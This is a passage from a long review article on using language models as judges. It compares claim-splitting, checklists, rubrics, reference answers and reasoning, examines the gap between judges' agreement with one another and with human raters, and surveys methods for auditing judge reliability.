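| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
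| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

On ASQA, an overall verdict was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than splitting the candidate, across four judges. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate was more accurate, but only by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was significant for just two judges. Splitting both the candidate and the reference did better than an overall verdict on ASQA but worse than splitting the reference alone, so it didn't simply combine the strengths of the two kinds of split.

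The kind of fault explains the reversal. Checking each claim in an answer can find a misconception, because the misconception is one of those claims, but an omission leaves no claim to check. If a judge split the landlord's notice into statements and checked each one, it would catch the wrong hours but could easily miss the absent phone number. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it split the candidate, compared with 87% when it split the reference. The landlord's checklist works like a split reference, because its questions came from the request.

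Part of the gap could have come from the prompts, since only the one for an overall verdict mentioned completeness, so Zhang tested other wordings on 50 ASQA answers. Opus still scored 78% when told to split the candidate answer into parts and check for completeness, compared with 88% to 94% when asked for an overall verdict.

The study tests the effect of telling a judge to split its judgement into claims more than the effect of actually splitting it. The requested output put the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge that followed this order would have given its verdict before writing out the claims. The study also had no rule for calculating the verdict from the claims.

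Zhang also based the correct labels on how the test was built, not on human ratings, and treated every omission as a fault. As a check, Zhang personally labelled 60 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 51. The other nine were all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered acceptable. One gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but left out when Congress passed it.

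Those nine answers reversed the ranking. With Zhang's labels, splitting the candidate beat an overall verdict by one or two answers out of 60 for each of three judges, and splitting the reference came last. Zhang did not include splitting both texts in this check. The ranking therefore depends on whether an omission counts as a fault, but one person's labels on 60 answers can't show which method agrees best with people in general, particularly as Zhang may have seen the judges' verdicts first.

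Splitting the reference is the strictest method on this point. Zhang also had two models write their own answers to 50 ASQA questions, and the judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of these answers as complete. Some of the answers probably left something out. But where people would accept such gaps, a judge that looks for every item in the reference will wrongly reject many answers.

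## Whether a stronger judge makes checklists and context unnecessary

In CheckEval, the checklist mostly helped judges that did badly without one, which suggests that better judges may not need it. On this view, written aids make up for missing skill, so they become less useful as models improve. The opposing view is that judges also lack information that skill can't supply. For example, a very capable judge could work out that a notice about a water outage should give the hours, but without seeing the landlord's request, it couldn't know that the landlord had said noon or whether the landlord wanted to explain the outage.

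Both views could be right about different aids. Tests by Kumar and colleagues show fairly conclusively that even a strong judge needs source material, since their most expensive judge did worse without the retrieved passages than their cheapest did with them. It is harder to say whether a strong judge needs criteria and reference answers, because it can sometimes supply them itself.

### Reasoning compared with written aids

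*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches directly, testing three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench. These models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict or answer at once. They learned to reason in general training, not in training as judges.

With reasoning switched off, the researchers tried four aids: up to seven graded examples, a rubric for the type of task, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combining the verdicts of several runs. They showed each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the 4B judge's accuracy in each category, the plain average across the four categories, and the compute needed relative to the basic prompt.

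| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several runs combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
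| Reasoning switched on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and took less than twice the computing. Seven examples raised it by 4.5 points but took eight times the computing, because the judge had to read all of them for every pair. The rubric and the reference answer took less computing than reasoning but raised accuracy only about half as much. Reasoning also added about 10 points for each of the smaller models. The computing figures count arithmetic operations, not time. A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes, so reasoning probably makes users wait longer than these figures suggest.

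The best method depended on the category. On reasoning tasks, which include maths and code, switching on reasoning added 19 points and the rubric added less than two. On safety, the rubric added 11 points and reasoning added less than four. The safety gap was wider for the 1.7B judge, which gained 13 points from the rubric and almost none from reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues explain that the safety rubrics spelled out what a correct refusal contains and penalised needless refusals. A judge can solve a maths problem by reasoning for longer, but it can't work out that way which requests someone else has decided to count as harmful.

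The smallest judge was too weak to benefit from most of these additions. Even with reasoning, it scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing. The rubric lowered its safety score, and the reference answer lowered its average score.

The study treats reasoning and written aids as alternatives, although a team could use both. Its main results don't include a judge that reasoned with a rubric or reference answer in the prompt, so they can't show whether reasoning makes those aids redundant. They show only that a small judge without a reference answer does better if it can reason.

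### Judges with an answer key

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In the study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams, ranging from physics problems to essays. Both models answered at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The same six combinations of model and effort then graded every answer three times.

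Each judge saw what Lin calls a rubric, meaning the official answer and the marking criteria, as far as the exam boards had published them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more powerful model, had extracted these rubrics from the exam papers once, in advance.

The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. More reasoning raised Luna's score as a candidate from 0.790 of full marks to 0.934, but changed the marks either model gave as a judge by at most 0.006. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, larger models from the same two companies, gave much the same marks as the cheaper judges. Similarly, three Claude judges using the same checklist passed nearly the same share of correct security reports.

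The 0.2% is less striking than it sounds because it covers only differences in the judges' average strictness. Disagreements about particular answers fall within the remaining 4.3%. The 95.6% also appears to include differences in difficulty between questions. On six of the 24 questions, the judge could give only full marks or none, which makes agreement easier.

In the more useful experiment, Lin removed parts of the guidance for 12 of the questions. Lin measured reliability as the share of score variation that reflects real differences between answers, so a reliability of 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Reliability was 0.880 with the full guidance and 0.888 with only the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

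Reasoning effort began to matter once all guidance was removed. Luna's marks then differed from those the judges had given with full guidance by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. Judges could still tell strong answers from weak ones on a maths question and one civics question, both of which they could apparently solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the answer key, the spread of marks shrank to about a third of its former size.

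This removes most of the conflict with the Qwen results. The Qwen judges had to solve a problem before they could grade it, so reasoning helped. Lin's judges already had the solution, and without it they needed reasoning too. Similarly, Krumdick and colleagues had found that a small Qwen judge given a correct reference matched GPT-4o judging without one.

The evidence that criteria are redundant is weaker. An official answer often makes the criteria obvious, so essays, which have no official answer, would be a fairer test. But the judges gave all six models' essays nearly the same marks, whether they had a 26-level scale or no guidance. No person marked the essays, so it is unclear whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. We also can't tell from the study whether people would have agreed with any of the other marks, although the judges always gave blank answers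 zero and gave official answers nearly full marks.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested a wider range of judges that were given the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Ten models, from small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, then marked each reply correct or incorrect by comparing it with a verified answer. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and switching from medium to low reasoning effort changed their accuracy by only 0.1 points.

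The 96.5% partly measures how well the judges agreed with one another. The researchers ran 60 versions of the test, varying the model, the prompt and the effort. If at least 90% of them gave the same verdict on a reply, that verdict became the correct label. This rule set 553 of the 600 labels. On 429 replies, all 60 versions agreed, so every version was automatically counted as correct. People labeled the other 47, and the judges matched those labels only 64.4% of the time.

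Neither figure is a good estimate of ordinary accuracy. The 64.4% is too low because it covers only the 47 replies on which the judges disagreed. The unanimous labels are probably mostly right, because comparing a reply with a verified answer is usually easy, but the method can't detect a mistake that all ten models make.

Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The next table shows these shares as counts, based on each model's 3,600 verdicts.

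| Judge | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 |

Switching the judge from Terra to Flash would raise the tested chatbot's score by about six percentage points, even if its answers stayed the same. Flash was grading replies from another Google model, so it may have favoured its own company's style of answer. The study can't confirm this because all the replies came from the same model.

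Lin found that the choice of judge hardly mattered, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff call it the main source of variation. Their results are similar, but they compared the differences between judges with different things. Average marks from Lin's judges, including the larger models, differed by up to 4.4% of full marks, which was much less than the differences between answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared judges with the effects of the prompt and reasoning effort, which were even smaller. A few points matter little when a team wants to separate good answers from bad ones, but they could decide which of two similar chatbots ranks first.

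### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate how toxic 521 sentences were, and compared their ratings with those of 15 people per sentence. This task had no verified answer to show the models. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, the models rated the sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did, after conversion to a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that the models took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

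Longer prompts that explained each number and gave rated examples reduced this error. Across all the scales, the longest prompts raised agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.910 to 0.941. They made almost no difference when the same models rated whether sentences were positive or negative, perhaps because zero has an obvious meaning there. Written guidance therefore still helped judges from 2026 when the scale was ambiguous. Some of the benefit may have come from the examples, which also showed the judges how people had rated similar sentences.

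More capable judges don't seem to overcome this kind of gap by themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch gave every judge the same criteria on nine human-labelled datasets, then tried more reasoning effort and more expensive models from the same companies. Neither changed their main conclusions, and the more expensive models repeated many of the cheaper ones' errors.

Seven of the datasets used graded scales, for qualities such as the grammar of learners' essays. On six of those, every language-model judge in the main test gave lower average ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow conventions that the written criteria don't mention, such as overlooking minor slips. If so, a better judge would apply the written criteria more exactly and still be too strict. Graded examples could reveal such a convention, but the judges in this study didn't have any.

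### Judging research proposals

Some standards are hard to write down. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether judges could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model in the main test, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each about 200 to 250 words long. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. Without these filters, researchers working separately agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

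The 77% is an estimate based on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person whose preference served as the label. It could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues removed to stop a few proposals from dominating the set. The labels also depend heavily on one researcher, who supplied 38 of the 92.

The judges had criteria, since they saw the rubric that the researchers had used. But applying much of that rubric requires already knowing what good research looks like. A proposal deserves a 5 if a full-time, experienced researcher might have suggested it, a 3 if a research trainee might pitch it over lunch, and a 1 if it is a typical idea from a language model. Raters are supposed to consider what good work in the area would look like, which the rubric can't specify. The judges also had no reference answer, and none could exist in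 the usual sense.

Even this rubric seems to have helped. The table shows accuracy for five judges with different guidance. The examples were other proposals with the researchers' scores and preferences.

| Judge | No guidance | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
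| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

All five judges scored higher with the rubric than with no guidance. Fable 5 gained 14 points, which is evidence against the idea that the strongest judges don't need criteria. The scores are noisy, though, because a judge that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. Kimi K3 scored 66% with both aids, which is higher than the best score in the main test, where judges had only the rubric.

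Examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 but made Opus 5 a worse judge. Baig and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges often used the examples to look for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and showing the judges that question could make them less accurate. Unlike the wrong documents in the RAGTruth test, the question was relevant, but the judges often focused on how well a proposal answered it, against the rubric's instructions. For the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

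A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither people nor models enough time or information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. More time and background might raise both scores, though it is hard to say whether the gap would narrow.

No model that Baig and colleagues tested came close to the researchers' estimated score. Fable 5 scored only slightly above chance. All the other models' scores, the lowest of which was about 41%, could have come from guessing.

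The low scores don't seem to come from a general weakness at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them design experiments, learn from the results and try again. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert on each task, reaching the same results with less than half the computing for experiments. The model could see from its experiments whether an idea had worked, while the judges in *TASTE* had to predict a preference without such feedback. Designing experiments is also a different skill from choosing between proposals, so the two results are compatible.

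### Which results really conflict

The gain from reasoning ranged from none to 12 points across these studies. The table compares the studies by what the judges already had.

| Test | Criteria supplied | Answer supplied | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 judges on RewardBench | No | No | About 10 points more accurate |
| Exam answers with guidance | Where published | Where published | Almost none |
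| Exam answers without guidance | No | No | Closer to the marks given with guidance |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Some prompts | Yes | None |
| Nine human-labelled datasets | Yes | Mostly not | Main conclusions unchanged |
| Research proposals | Yes, but loosely worded | No | 12 points for Fable 5, mixed for others |

The exam results and the Qwen results don't conflict, because reasoning made little difference when the judge had the answer and often helped when it didn't. The results on the nine human-labelled datasets are harder to explain, because more reasoning changed little there even though most of the judges' prompts contained no answer. One likely reason is that the researchers were increasing the reasoning of judges that already reasoned, while the Qwen test compared reasoning with none. Going from no reasoning to some may help far more than any increase after that.

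That explanation doesn't account for the results on research proposals, where Fable 5 also reasoned at every setting but its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest. It was the only one of five models that improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring one at a time. It may have had relevant knowledge that took longer to apply, but with only 92 pairs, the difference between Fable 5 and the other models could also be luck.

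The studies also differ on whether criteria help. Removing them made no measurable difference to exam marks, but adding them improved safety verdicts by 11 points and Fable 5's choices by 14. In RubricBench, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also gained far more from human-written criteria than from their own. The exam judges could infer what mattered from the official answer, but in the other tests much of what mattered depended on what someone had decided, and even strong judges guessed those decisions poorly.

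## Whether agreement shows that a judge is right

Most of the studies so far measured how often judges agreed with human raters or with other judges. Concluding from these figures that a judge is right assumes that judges who agree with each other also agree with people, and that the people are right. Either assumption can be wrong. Five judges that hadn't seen the landlord's request might all pass the notice with the wrong hours, and an assistant who had misremembered the hours might pass it too.

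### Making judges agree with one another

When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting such criteria brings judges closer to people or only to each other. They used five judges from three companies and three datasets that people had already labelled: news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and replies from Topical-Chat. The procedure had four steps:

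1. Claude Opus 5.5 split each rubric into separate clauses, except for HealthBench, whose 34 criteria stayed as they were.
2. The judges marked a fifth of the material clause by clause, and the researchers counted how often each pair of judges disagreed on each clause.
3. Opus rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five per quality and never more than half. It saw the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. It also added examples to a clause if the judges had unanimously passed some outputs and failed others.
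4. The judges scored the rest of the material with the original and the edited rubrics.

Any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so the researchers included a control. They randomly drew the same number of clauses from those they hadn't selected, and Opus edited them in the same way. The experiment took 129,770 requests.

In the table, human agreement is Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rho for Topical-Chat, so the figures are comparable only within a dataset.

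| Dataset | Rubric | Inter-judge agreement (alpha) | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| | Disputed clauses edited | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| | Other clauses edited | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Original | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| | Disputed clauses edited | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| | Other clauses edited | 0.359 | 0.665 |
| Topical-Chat | Original | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| | Disputed clauses edited | 0.685 | 0.735 |
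| | Other clauses edited | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, editing the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control, so the judges' disagreements had pointed to clauses that they read differently. The judges' agreement with humans (tau) did not detectably change. It fell by 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

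Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor couldn't know which reading the human raters had in mind. Suppose judges disagree about "Is it polite?" in the landlord's checklist, and the editor changes it to "Does it say please?" The judges will now agree, but the landlord may have cared more about the apology. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with a few human labels or the raters' original instructions.

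On the other two datasets, no effect met the criteria the researchers had set in advance. On Topical-Chat, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the required 0.05. On HealthBench, the edits changed only five of the 34 criteria. Those five applied to 15% of the test cases, and none of them gained an example. Human agreement fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both were weak tests of the method, so they don't support it or count much against it.

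The SummEval result is weaker evidence against the method for two reasons. First, the edited rubrics were lists of clauses, and converting the original rubric into a list had already lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480. Compared with the unedited list, the edits to disputed clauses slightly raised agreement with people, though the control edits raised it more. Second, tau compares people's scores with the average of the five judges' scores. Averaging already cancels some of each judge's quirks, so the method might still help a team that uses only one judge.

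Judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with humans can also rise together. CheckEval raised both, though it raised agreement between judges much more. Han and Kim cite another method, CalibratedRubric, which brought verdicts closer to human labels by discarding criteria that judges couldn't agree on. This worked better than rewriting the criteria, perhaps because nobody has to guess what a discarded criterion meant.

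Judges can also agree on a plain mistake. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. While checking their set-up, Han and Kim wrote a response made up entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which come from different companies, both marked the criterion as met. Haiku did so even though its own explanation correctly noted that the response should fail.

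Judges from the same company may share more of these habits. On SummEval, the average kappa between three Claude judges was 0.71, compared with 0.58 between three small judges from different companies. But the Claude group included larger models, so the difference may come partly from size.

### Agreeing with people's preferences and finding the correct answer

The second inference is easiest to test on questions whose right answer doesn't depend on opinion. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on both MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer people preferred, and JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. The next table shows kappa for five of the judges.

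| Judge | MT-Bench (preferred answer) | JudgeBench (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

Over three generations of OpenAI models, agreement with people's preferences hardly changed, while agreement with the correct answers nearly doubled. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that chose its judge by MT-Bench alone would pick Llama over GPT-5.4, although Llama is much worse at recognising correct answers.

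One likely reason is that the judges had little room to improve on MT-Bench. Excluding comparisons that people called ties, the 21 judges matched people's choices 79% to 85% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues had found that people matched each other 81% of the time. Once a judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, their votes can't show whether a newer judge is better. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of several newer models, including GPT-5.4, so the gap on JudgeBench might be wider in normal use.

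### What a pooled score hides

Many questions have no correct answer, so researchers combine several people's scores into one label and treat it as the truth. This can make a judge look better than people. If three people score a summary 2, 3 and 5, the median is 3. A judge that gives it a 3 matches the label perfectly, while the people differ from one another by one to three points.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three earlier studies of judges in software engineering. They compared each judge with a fairer baseline, which was how well each person agreed with the median of the others. They also sorted the items by how closely the raters had agreed.

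In one study, six people and GPT-4 scored 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for the scores on how well each message explained the reason for the change.

| Human scores | Share of messages | GPT-4 and the median | People with one another | One person and the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
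| All messages | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six the same | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One point apart | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 scores higher than people in the usual comparison, 0.75 against 0.69, but slightly lower in the fairer one. The overall 0.75 also doesn't show that GPT-4 did worst on the messages where people were unanimous, which is where a judge's disagreement is hardest to justify. Lopsided scores can lower alpha, which may explain part of the low figure on those messages.

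On the most disputed half of the messages, GPT-4 seemed far ahead of people, but its lead over the fairer baseline was only 0.06, which could be chance. Even that baseline is biased against people on these messages, because the researchers selected them for the raters' disagreement and then used the same ratings to measure how well people do.

On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo had led the fairer baseline by 0.43. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues had one human rater act as the judge and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. The rater led by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4 Turbo, tested the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its earlier lead was therefore not evidence that it judged disputed cases better than people.

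Newer models did not clearly improve on the judges from the original studies. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the earlier judge in at most four of nine comparisons. But the test favoured the older judges, because the original researchers had picked them as the best on this material and the newer models had to use the same prompts.

He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement. For cases where a single number is needed, they propose a score on which 0 means no better than random and 1 means as close to individual raters as the raters are to one another:

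weight = random distance − human distance (or 0 if this is negative)

score = sum of weight × (random distance − judge distance) / sum of weight × (random distance − human distance)

Each distance is an average difference in points. The human distance is between pairs of raters, and the other two are between the raters and either a random scorer or the judge. Here is their worked example, with scores from 1 to 5:

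| Human scores | Judge's score | Random distance | Human distance | Judge distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | Any | 1.73 | 2.67 | Any | 0.00 |

The judge's score is 0.60. The third item doesn't affect it because people agreed on that item less than they would have by scoring at random. GPT-4 scored 0.87 when judging how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. The score gives little weight to disputed items, so a judge could score well and still be unreliable on the cases where people most want help.

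### Expert raters

Experts also disagree with one another, for reasons other than carelessness. Han and Kim's HealthBench test left about 18% of its 799 cases out of the comparison with physicians, apparently because the physicians' verdicts were tied. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the sources of such disagreement in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), and Han and Kim cite their paper as evidence that there is a limit to how well any judge can do on HealthBench. A judge's low score on HealthBench may therefore reflect the physicians' disagreements as well as its own mistakes.

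Narrow criteria can leave judges much less to disagree about. *SLR-Eval* tests whether AI systems can find the flaws in proposals for changing large software projects. Its 1,726 yes-or-no criteria come from problems the projects' maintainers raised. For example, one proposal would have let two jobs each hold half of the processors both needed, so neither could ever start. A judge only has to decide whether an AI system's review makes a given point.

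Two people checked 852 of these decisions and agreed with each other on 89.6% of them, for a kappa of 0.75. A single judge verdict agreed with one of them on 89.9%, for an average kappa of 0.74. On this task, a judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

The benchmark itself uses nine verdicts per criterion, three from each of three judges. The majority of the nine matched 95.8% of the decisions on which both people agreed. The comparison of single verdicts is fairer because the 95.8% figure has no human equivalent, since the two people agreed on all of those decisions by definition.

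Even this result shows only whether judges apply the maintainers' criteria as people would, not whether the criteria are complete. If an AI system found a real flaw that no maintainer had noticed, neither the judges nor the two checkers would give it credit. The benchmark's designers acknowledge this and leave such points unjudged.

### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a rater

People don't need to agree perfectly for a judge to be useful. A team might reasonably ask only that replacing one of its raters with a judge would do no harm. Calderon and colleagues proposed a way to check this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025):

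1. Have several people and the judge label the same small set of items.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, see whether the judge or that person agrees better with everyone else. If they do equally well, count it for both.
3. Test statistically whether the judge does at least as well as that person, with a small allowance for the judge being cheaper.
4. Repeat with each person left out. The judge passes if it holds its own against at least half of them.

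Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara check the landlord's notices. The table shows the step in which the team leaves out Ana.

| Notice | Ben | Cara | Ana | Judge | Closer to Ben and Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Equal |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Judge |
| 3 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Equal |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Ana |
| 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Equal |

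The judge and Ana each did at least as well as the other on four of the five notices. They are level so far, though a real test would need many more notices. Both are measured against the same two people, which avoids the unfair comparison that He and colleagues criticised.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets and found that models could sometimes replace people. The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and some human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed groups agree among themselves about as well as the all-human groups do. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

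Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, instead asked whether a judge falls within the human range. Three people and 54 judges scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. The next step compared the judge's average kappa with people, about 0.8 for the best judges, with the kappas between people:

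z = (judge's average kappa with people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

Han and colleagues called a judge "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and 23 judges were in that range. Four others had a z above 1, meaning they agreed with people unusually well.

The boundary between these two groups is unreliable. The three human raters form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. The study also recalculated the human average for each judge, so the model Bagel 34B made the top group with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 missed it with 0.806.

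Han and colleagues say they can't tell whether the top four judges are more reliable than people or just ignore subtleties that people notice. If two people each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other 82% of the time, but a judge that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time. A better judge would therefore score above the human range. But if people disagree because some answers are open to interpretation, a judge could also score above that range by always siding with the majority.

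A judge can also score lower on all of these tests for being right when people share a mistake. Raters using Asgari and colleagues' hand-written checks would have passed the security reports that left out an unplanned risk, so a judge that noticed the risk would have scored lower for disagreeing with them.

### Auditing a judge

Companies have begun to turn these findings into advice. Google's guidance from October 2026, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, recommends three checks:

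- Score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
- Use several judges. Each can score a single criterion, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and at least two different models can score the same output.

Norman and colleagues propose a similar list but add two tests that Google's three checks don't cover. First, they swap the order of the answers, and treat a judge as suspect if it repeats its verdicts more than 95% of the time but picks the first answer less than 40% or more than 60% of the time. Second, they use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers, which would have exposed Llama's weakness.

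The order of the checks also matters. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge with people only after the judge passes a consistency test. The test adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to the prompt, then uses a statistical model from educational testing to separate the quality of each text from the effect of the wording. If trivial edits change how the judge scores, its agreement with people under one prompt is weak evidence that it will agree with them under another.

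Google's suggestion to compare two models is the one most open to misuse. According to Lagonsin, the guidance presents agreement between models as a way to spot a decline in quality without immediate human review. A growing gap between two judges is a good reason to call in a person, but agreement is weaker evidence because both models may make the same mistake, as Haiku and Luna did when they passed a response made up entirely of questions.
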